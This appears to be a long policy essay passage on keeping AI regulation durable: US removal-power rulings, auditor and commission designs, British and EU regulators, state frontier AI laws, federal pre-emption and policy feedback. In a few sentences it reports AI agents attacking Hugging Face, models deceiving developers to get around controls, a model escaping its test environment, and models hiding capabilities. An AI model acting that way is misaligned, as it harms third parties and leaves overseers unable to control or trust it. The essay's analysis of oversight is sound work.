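Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no rule on dismissal and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies. In her view, Congress had given these bodies so much power because no president would fully control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of her concern, writing that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, now under the president's control.

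Observers disagree about how much will change. A commentator at Tech Policy Press expects a relatively minor increase in presidential power, because presidents already steered these agencies by nominating members and choosing their chairs. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy to swing more from one presidency to the next. Gibson Dunn's forecast looks more convincing on turnover, because although presidents could always gain control of an agency eventually, staggered terms at the FTC gave companies and the public up to four years' notice.

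### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court let her stay while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It also upheld the limit on dismissing governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

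Roberts justified the exception with history, arguing that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and which influenced the money supply without full presidential control. He also wrote that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country gave up an independent bank (NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026)). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Elena Kagan had argued a year earlier that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as that of other agencies (Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025)).

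Even this protection has limits. The ruling did not decide whether the alleged fraud is sufficient cause for removal, and Roberts noted that nothing stops Trump from "trying again" with the proper procedure. In August 2026 a White House aide wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her, and gave her until 26 August to respond, according to The Journal's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*.

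An AI regulator could hardly use the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection, and AI regulation has no close precedent from that period.

### What Congress can still give an AI commission

The two rulings say more about what an AI body does than about what Congress calls it.

| Work of the body | Can Congress limit dismissal of its heads? |
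|---|---|
| Writing binding rules for developers | No |
| Licensing models or ordering a pause | Almost certainly not |
| Fining companies in its own hearings, or suing them | No |
| Investigating and reporting to Congress, with no power over companies | Probably |
| Hearing appeals as a specialist court | Undecided |

The "almost certainly" is based on the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", which closely describes stopping a company's training run.

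Congress could still create a commission with all these powers and with members from both parties, but it would have to assume that every future president will control any power it grants. A president could leave the commission idle or use it against a company he dislikes. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. Wilf-Townsend reports that a federal court blocked the move. A licensing power would give such an administration a much stronger way to act against a company it dislikes.

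A new AI law would do better without a limit on dismissal, because adding one in the hope that the Court changes its mind could backfire. In earlier cases the Court removed the invalid clause and kept the rest of the law. But it didn't decide whether to do the same for the FTC, and the law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to argue that agencies' other powers are compromised too.

Procedural rules offer more protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes among the tools Congress still has. A proposal published in The Bulwark would let agencies act only when members of both parties hold seats.

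Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party has three seats. The president can't use the commission against a disfavoured company without at least one opponent's vote. Firing both opponents doesn't help him, because the remaining three members can't act. The four-vote rule is therefore a real barrier to abuse, but it also lets a president who wants no regulation stop the commission from acting by firing two members.

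A commission that can't act helps companies if they may release models unless it objects. But if they need its certificate first, no new model can be released, and the industry itself will press the president to fill the seats. Congress might back down and grant an exemption, but it would at least have to do so openly.

### Other places to put expertise

Charging AI companies fees for their own supervision would protect a regulator's budget better than annual funding does, provided Congress lets it spend the money without a yearly vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. Fees also don't protect the people in charge. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the commission's members, in June 2025 without giving a cause. An AI regulator would also depend on only a handful of companies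 for its fees. If five paid equal shares, losing one would cost the regulator a fifth of its income, which would give it a reason to avoid displeasing any of them.

**Civil service protection.** Testers and engineers who keep their jobs when the leadership changes preserve methods and records that a new government would need years to rebuild. *Trump v. Slaughter* didn't decide whether Congress can still protect such employees. Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling leaves room to argue that it can't, and the law professor Gillian Metzger found it striking that the Court mentioned no exception for the civil service (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A president may not need a new ruling to remove these employees because, as Gorsuch points out, presidents can reclassify jobs as policy-making, which takes them outside the normal protections. An AI law could make reclassification harder by limiting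 test staff to measurement and separating them from anyone who advises on policy.

**A testing office that works for Congress.** The majority said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, so an office of this kind is the safest route to a protected leader. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has a head who serves a 15-year term and whom the president can't fire. A similar AI office could test models and publish results, though it couldn't order a company to do anything. Elections for Congress could also threaten it. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science for more than twenty years, until a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

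The main advantage Wilf-Townsend sees in licensed private auditors is that a president can't fire the head of a private firm. The firms could also pay enough to hire scarce specialists. The government would still license the auditors, so politicians could interfere when a licence came up for renewal, but they would have fewer opportunities than in an agency they direct every day.

Auditors may please whoever pays them. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically under-reported pollution. Under a new system introduced by the researchers, auditors were assigned to factories at random, earned fixed fees from a common pool and had their work checked. Their reports became more accurate, and pollution fell. The study suggests that payment and selection matter as much as the auditors' skill. Auditing AI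 would be harder, because an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney again the next day, while experts may disagree about whether a model is hiding a capability.

**State regulators and courts.** The ruling concerns only federal officers, so states can still protect their own. California's privacy agency, for example, has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the two legislative chambers appoint one each, so a new governor can't replace the majority alone. Federal judges, who serve for life, could also decide whether a pause is justified. Congress could, for example, let the commerce secretary halt a model for two weeks and require a court order for anything longer. This would restrain a secretary acting out of spite, but it wouldn't help if the secretary never sought an order.

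Private auditors, assigned at random and paid from pooled fees, look like the strongest of these options for routine testing. An office working for Congress could usefully check their work by repeating a sample of their tests and publishing any large disagreement. Neither would have the power to stop a dangerous model, and in the United States that power will probably stay with someone the president can fire.

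### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no constitutional obstacle of this kind. Under the Commons business committee's proposal, as SCL describes it, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result, with power to pause high-risk training. Separating the regulator from the institute may also encourage companies to share more with the institute's scientists, who couldn't punish them, and it gives the regulator less reason to defend the tests, since it doesn't run them.

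But the independence of British regulators depends heavily on ministers' restraint. In January 2025 the government pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the competition regulator, because it wanted more emphasis on economic growth, and it didn't need to change the law to do so. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business. An AI regulator that slowed a large investment would probably face similar pressure, so the proposed bill would need to state the grounds for dismissing the regulator's head and require ministers to publish their reasons.

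The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is part of a department of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. That protects it from national elections, since no single government can dismiss the Commission, and the European Parliament can dismiss only the entire Commission, by a two-thirds vote. The office has no comparable protection from the Commission itself, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European industry. If fining an American developer conflicts with those aims, the Commission has to choose between them. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about dangerous models, but the Commission decides how to respond.

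The European Central Bank has much stronger protection because the EU's treaties guarantee its independence. Giving an AI regulator the same status would require all member states to agree to a treaty change, and they are very unlikely to do so soon.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

All these protections face a serious democratic objection. An AI regulator would decide how much danger the public must live with, and in exchange for what benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 500 lives a year through better medicines but carries a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, so blocking the model would save more lives on average. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is 200 lives a year, and releasing it would save more. Many people would still oppose release, because they care more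 about avoiding catastrophe than an average implies. Experts can improve the estimate of the odds, but they have no special authority on how much a catastrophe should count.

The experts also have interests of their own. Most people qualified to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, hope to, or have campaigned against those companies. If the experts running a protected regulator get the balance wrong, voters can't remove them. Roberts argues in *Trump v. Slaughter* that when officials answer to the president, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The objection applies equally to a regulator that is too lax. A protected body that had grown close to the industry could let dangerous models through for years, even if the public elected one government after another to stop it.

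Unelected regulators can end up deciding how much risk the public should bear, as happened with nuclear power in the United States. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left it to define that term. In 1986 the commissioners, rather than voters or legislators, chose a numerical goal, which may be a sensible one. Under it, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already faced.

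Central banks are a possible model for giving a regulator independence while keeping elected politicians responsible for its goals. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and unelected officials at the Bank of England choose the interest rate to meet it. The British committee's proposal for AI divides responsibility in the same way.

The reply works less well for AI, because nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. If Parliament set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the regulator would have to guess whether a model met it, and the regulator's attitude to risk would influence the guess. Legislators could leave the regulator less discretion by choosing limits that testers can check. For example, they could require a pause if a model escapes from a specified type of secure computer system, or if it lets people without scientific training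 complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Such limits would need regular revision, but elected politicians would have chosen them.

Politicians can also keep the power to overrule the regulator, as long as they have to use it publicly. The British Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. Ministers did not use this power during a financial crisis or a pandemic. An American president can now overrule most regulators privately, by threatening to fire them. Congress probably can't remove that threat, but it could require an AI regulator to publish any White House instruction about a particular model within a few days. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies, though it has not ruled on a requirement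 like this one.

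## Using state laws as a hedge against federal reversal

A president can't change state law by revoking a federal order or firing a regulator. Less than a year after Trump ended the federal reporting duty for AI developers, California's SB 53 began requiring reports on models above the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

State laws could therefore preserve some protection while the federal government abandons or neglects its own. But they work as a hedge only if they affect what companies do in other states and the federal government can't easily override them all at once.

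### How one state can set a national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. If California makes the developer assess the model for catastrophic risk, the results are just as valid for users in Ohio, and anyone can read a safety plan on a public website. A developer that withdrew from California would give up a market of nearly 40 million people. Political scientists call this spread of a state's rules beyond its borders the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers often met those standards across the country because building two versions of a car cost more.

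The effect is weaker when a company can cheaply treat one state differently. For example, a chatbot provider can detect where users are and show a warning only to those in the state that requires it. The effect is also weaker in small markets. If a rule cost a company $30 million a year, the company would comply to stay in a state that earned it $100 million, but it would leave a state that earned it $5 million. A state also needs some connection to the company. Illinois's law applies only to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois, so it probably doesn't cover a laboratory that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only internally.

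The Constitution allows states considerable influence beyond their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the farmers affected were in other states.

### The frontier laws compared

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws on developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on auditors that California also passed in September 2026.

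| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Firms that audit AI systems for compliance with California law |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours; register every year | Register with the state, stay independent of the company audited, keep reports for ten years |
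| Audits | Not required | Not required | Independent audit every year | Voluntary for developers |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Registration due to open in 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 |

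All three laws on developers shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws together amount to a de facto national standard.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold, while the EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Illinois audits also have a weakness, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, although the auditor sees unredacted documents and its pay can't depend on the result. The audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

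SB 53 may also miss serious accidents. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have met neither test. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should expand reporting to cover loss of control more generally.

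California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026 anyway. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that states can act against AI companies under general laws, which most federal proposals to override state AI rules would leave in place.

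### Federal attempts to remove the laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they tried again that November. Jones Walker note that the pre-emption language stayed out of the annual defence bill after substantial resistance from both parties.

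Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, issued on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband programme after networks were built. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

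In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A House draft in June proposed a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation.

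The White House also pressured Utah before the state had a law to challenge. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a bill to require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill. Republican politicians can evidently defy the president on this issue and keep their voters.

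The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the law before a court ruled. At the end of November, it was still an open question whether the department's AI task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress acted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then the department had merged the task force into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates criminal cases. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so the threat of lawsuits remains.

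### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order can override a state law only if it uses power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider certain convictions, as an international court required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that Bush's memorandum didn't bind the state.

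Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. The failed moratorium was an attempt to do this. Courts can also find implied pre-emption in a statute that doesn't mention state law. They may conclude that Congress meant to regulate a whole field alone, as it did with the radiation safety of nuclear plants. Or they may find a conflict, because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

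Under the obstruction test, a weak federal law could override stronger state ones. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal regulation had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a car should have had an airbag. If Congress deliberately left AI audits voluntary, developers could similarly argue that Illinois's compulsory audits obstruct federal policy. A clause in the federal law preserving stricter state rules would help states counter that argument.

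The Federal Trade Commission's position is weaker because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI for a state law to conflict with. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the federal drug regulator's claim that its labelling rules displaced state lawsuits. Since *Loper Bright*, courts have had even less reason to defer to an agency about pre-emption.

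Companies and the Justice Department can still challenge state laws on constitutional grounds without a new statute. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content, because the law probably violated free speech rights. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are vulnerable to a similar challenge because they all require companies to publish documents about risk. The funding condition can work without a court victory, since a state that wants the money may weaken its law first.

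### Three laws and one shared risk

Suppose three states have similar laws and each law has a 0.8 chance of surviving the next five years. These figures are invented. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three fail is $0.2^3$, or 0.008, so the chance that at least one survives is 0.992. Now add a 30% chance that Congress pre-empts all three together. The chance that at least one survives falls to

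$$0.7 \times 0.992 \approx 0.69.$$

Adding more states barely helps. With ten such laws the chance is still only 0.70, because they all share the risk of federal pre-emption. Cutting that risk from 30% to 10% would raise the three-state figure to 0.89. Once three large states have a law, supporters would do better to oppose pre-emption than to seek a fourth state.

The calculation applies only to duties that all three laws contain. Only Illinois requires audits, so in this example the audit requirement has a 56% chance of surviving ($0.7 \times 0.8$). A second state with the same requirement would raise that to 67%.

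The three laws share risks besides action by Congress. A Supreme Court ruling against compulsory safety reports could end that requirement in every state. All three laws use the same computing threshold, so they would miss the same models. New York made its law more like California's in March 2026, which lowered compliance costs but also made the two laws more likely to fail for the same reason.

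After the midterms, pre-emption by Congress looks much less likely. National Law Review notes that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. But the outgoing Congress sits until January, and Jones Walker warn that pre-emption can reappear in a must-pass bill.

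### What states cannot do

States can't replace a federal testing programme. The federal review of frontier models uses classified tests, and state officials generally have no access to classified information. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office receives companies' own summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but not the models themselves. A state also can't control chip exports or make a treaty, so it has no direct way to slow a foreign developer.

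States can at least build some expertise of their own. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover its costs. But even Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

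### States change course too

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It also selects models by size but imposes much lighter duties.

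New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments lowered the penalties and replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

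Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier models as such. The state postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the state postponed the act before Trump's order and the lawsuits.

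None of these changes followed a change of governor. Newsom, Hochul and Colorado's Jared Polis each revised their own position, much as Trump did in Washington. Elections still matter for enforcement, which depends mainly on state attorneys general. Private parties can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws, so an attorney general who loses interest could leave those laws largely unused. State elections also aren't fully independent of one another. Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, and a swing the other way could weaken support for AI laws in several states at once.

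### One national rule or a federal minimum

Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argues that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. States may define AI products differently, and their laws can conflict. For example, one state may require a website to verify users' ages while another restricts the data it needs to do so. Small companies find these differences hardest to manage. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate is weak evidence.

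Relying on state laws also raises a democratic objection, because if every developer follows the strictest state, Illinois legislators effectively set policy for people in other states who can't vote them out.

The case for uniform rules is weaker for frontier developers than for most businesses. The three state laws share their main definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Where reporting deadlines differ, a developer can comply with all three laws by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk.

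EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Such a federal minimum would extend protection to every state without relying entirely on one president's willingness to enforce the law. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a federal safety law has a 50% chance of being properly enforced. If it displaces all state laws, the public has a 50% chance of protection. If one equally good state law remains, with an independent 80% chance of enforcement, the chance that at least one is properly enforced is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 90%.

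Schruers could reply that a federal minimum leaves companies with the same patchwork they have now. Congress could reduce that problem by borrowing a clause from Illinois. Under SB 315, a developer can comply with a federal standard instead of the state's rules if the state's emergency management agency judges the two substantially equivalent. A company would then follow one set of rules as long as the federal standard was good enough, and the state could withdraw its approval if a later administration weakened that standard.

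## Creating groups with a reason to defend the rules

Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, which will give the auditors a financial reason to oppose repeal. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy changes later politics, for instance by creating groups that defend or attack it. A safety rule with strong enough defenders might survive even under a government that dislikes it.

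### How policies create their own politics

Pierson (1993) argues in *When Effect Becomes Cause* that policies feed back into politics mainly by giving people resources and incentives, and by giving them information that shapes how they understand politics. For example, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, the public health insurance that Congress created for them in 1965.

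AI safety has no such obvious group of beneficiaries. AI safety rules more closely resemble the reforms examined in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes as made for the general public without the support of powerful interest groups. Patashnik argues that these reforms last when they destroy the old network of interests around a policy. After Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, it abolished the board that had set them, and airlines reorganized their routes around hubs. Returning to the old system would have been expensive even for airlines that had opposed deregulation. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left in place the committees that grant them, and Congress went on to add new ones.

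A policy can become harder to reverse if it creates groups that benefit from it, prompts investments that would lose value if it ended, builds new state capacity, or changes what the public expects. It can also provoke a backlash that weakens it.

### The Affordable Care Act

Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in March 2010 with no Republican votes. It subsidised private insurance and paid states to extend Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. It also stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill, and fined most people who stayed uninsured.

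Republicans had promised for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act when they took control of Congress and the presidency in 2017. By then about 20 million people had gained insurance and 31 states had extended Medicaid, some of them under Republican governors. The House passed a repeal bill by 217 votes to 213. In July the Senate rejected a narrower one by 51 to 49, after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave 16 million more people uninsured by 2026.

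The threat of repeal seems to have made the law more popular. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who viewed it favourably rose from 43% in November 2016 to 50% in July 2017.

Some of the law did not last. In December 2017 Congress cut the fine for staying uninsured to zero. The fine was meant to hold down premiums by keeping healthy people in the market, but the people who paid it saw only the cost. In 2025 Congress passed a budget law with deep cuts to Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office expected that law's health provisions to leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034.

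### The clean energy credits

The same budget law cut back the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which had also passed without Republican votes. By several counts, more than three-quarters of the factory investment that companies announced afterwards was in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits. Four months later, at least 19 of them voted for the budget law, which only two House Republicans voted against.

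The credit for buying an electric car ended in September 2025. To qualify for credits, wind and solar farms had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, carbon capture and most battery manufacturing for longer.

Stuart Kasdin, a researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center, finds that programmes usually survive better when they work through the tax code. The credits worked through the tax code, but wind and solar still lost most of their support.

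| Form of feedback | Affordable Care Act in 2017 | Clean energy credits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | About 20 million newly insured people | Mostly companies, with workers who may not have known about the credits |
| Costly investments | Hospitals and state budgets relied on Medicaid money | Many factories were unfinished |
| State capacity | New insurance marketplaces and larger Medicaid programmes | Little beyond the tax agency |
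| Public expectations | Insurers must accept people who are ill | Weak |
| Backlash | Strong against the fine | Strong against electric car subsidies |

### Why one survived and the other did not

Repealing the health law would have taken insurance from people who knew they had it, whereas cutting the credits mainly hurt projects that didn't exist yet. Wind and solar farms already under construction could still claim the credits, so the companies with the most at stake had less reason to fight the cut.

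What else was in each bill also mattered. The Senate's 2017 bill dealt almost entirely with health care, while the 2025 bill extended Trump's tax cuts and used the energy savings to help pay for them. A Republican who wanted to save the credits had to vote against the tax cuts too.

Policy feedback can't explain the whole difference, because three Republican senators opposed each bill. The health bill failed in 2017 because the party had only 52 seats. The party had 53 in 2025, so the vote was tied and the vice president's vote passed the bill.

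The credits that survived are perhaps the best guide for AI. Nuclear companies and oil companies with carbon capture projects already had influence in the Republican Party, while many solar and battery companies only had factories in Republican districts. A rule probably gains more from defenders the next governing party already listens to than from money spent in that party's districts.

### Making a prevented accident visible

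If a safety test prevents an AI accident, the people who would have been harmed don't know it. Companies do see the cost of testing, so a duty to test models resembles the health law's fine more than its insurance.

Governments can make part of the benefit visible. When testers find a flaw in banking or hospital software, the bank or hospital gets a repair it can point to. Public reports of near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage, would give legislators something to cite when opponents called the rules useless, though they wouldn't show how far the rules had reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

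### Who might defend frontier AI rules

| Group | Reason to defend a rule | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | They earn fees from compulsory audits | They may defend easy audits |
| Evaluators who test models | They gain access to models and funding | There are few of them, and many depend on the developers |
| Insurers | Better tests help them price claims | They can exclude AI risks instead |
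| Security firms | They sell protection for models | They also sell protection when there is no rule |
| Companies already complying | They want rivals to bear the same cost | They may prefer rules that keep out new competitors |
| Employees of AI companies | They see problems first and are hard to replace | Their shares may lose value if development slows |
| Communities harmed by an incident | They know what went wrong | They may organise only after the damage |

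Auditors alone would be a weak counterweight to developers. As an invented example, if five developers each paid 10 million dollars a year for audits and the auditors kept a tenth as profit, repeal would save the developers 50 million dollars a year and cost the auditors only 5 million in profit. Large accounting firms would be more useful allies because they already have clients and contacts in both parties. Tonya Ugoretz of PwC told MeriTalk that she expects policy discussions to cover independent model evaluations, a service that firms like hers could sell.

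Employees have already shown some influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation. He then backed out of giving a second $25 million amid "massive pushback" from OpenAI staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Democratic representative-elect Manny Rutinel has proposed whistleblower protection, which would make it safer for employees to speak up.

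In the earlier model of compliance, companies that already comply with a rule have less reason to want it repealed. But the public distrusts rules that companies write. In a July survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Franzen cites a Semafor report of one case of industry influence, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the language that became the White House Accord.

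Banks, hospitals and power companies may be the most promising defenders of the rules, although they rarely appear in debates about frontier AI. They would suffer from AI-enabled cyberattacks, politicians of both parties listen to them, and they gain only if the tests find dangers. So far there is little evidence that they would campaign for frontier rules.

### Broad support from the public

Polls in 2026 found large majorities in favor of AI safety rules. Verasight found that 89% of Americans wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the poll didn't show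 which respondents would choose if safety conflicted with staying ahead.

About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few respondents thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. That may help a rule last, since a new government has less to gain from repealing something voters don't associate with its opponents.

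It is harder to tell how strongly people feel. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, but that figure combines two issues. In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Someone who supports safety tests but votes on electricity prices won't do much to protect the tests.

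### Data centres are a separate issue

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. The town of Sunbury banned large facilities with 79% support, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

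Ohio voters talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secrecy. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 72% of people who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). But the pollsters offered only those reasons, so the poll couldn't have measured worries about AI itself.

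Better evidence that opposition to local data centres is distinct from support for AI regulation comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

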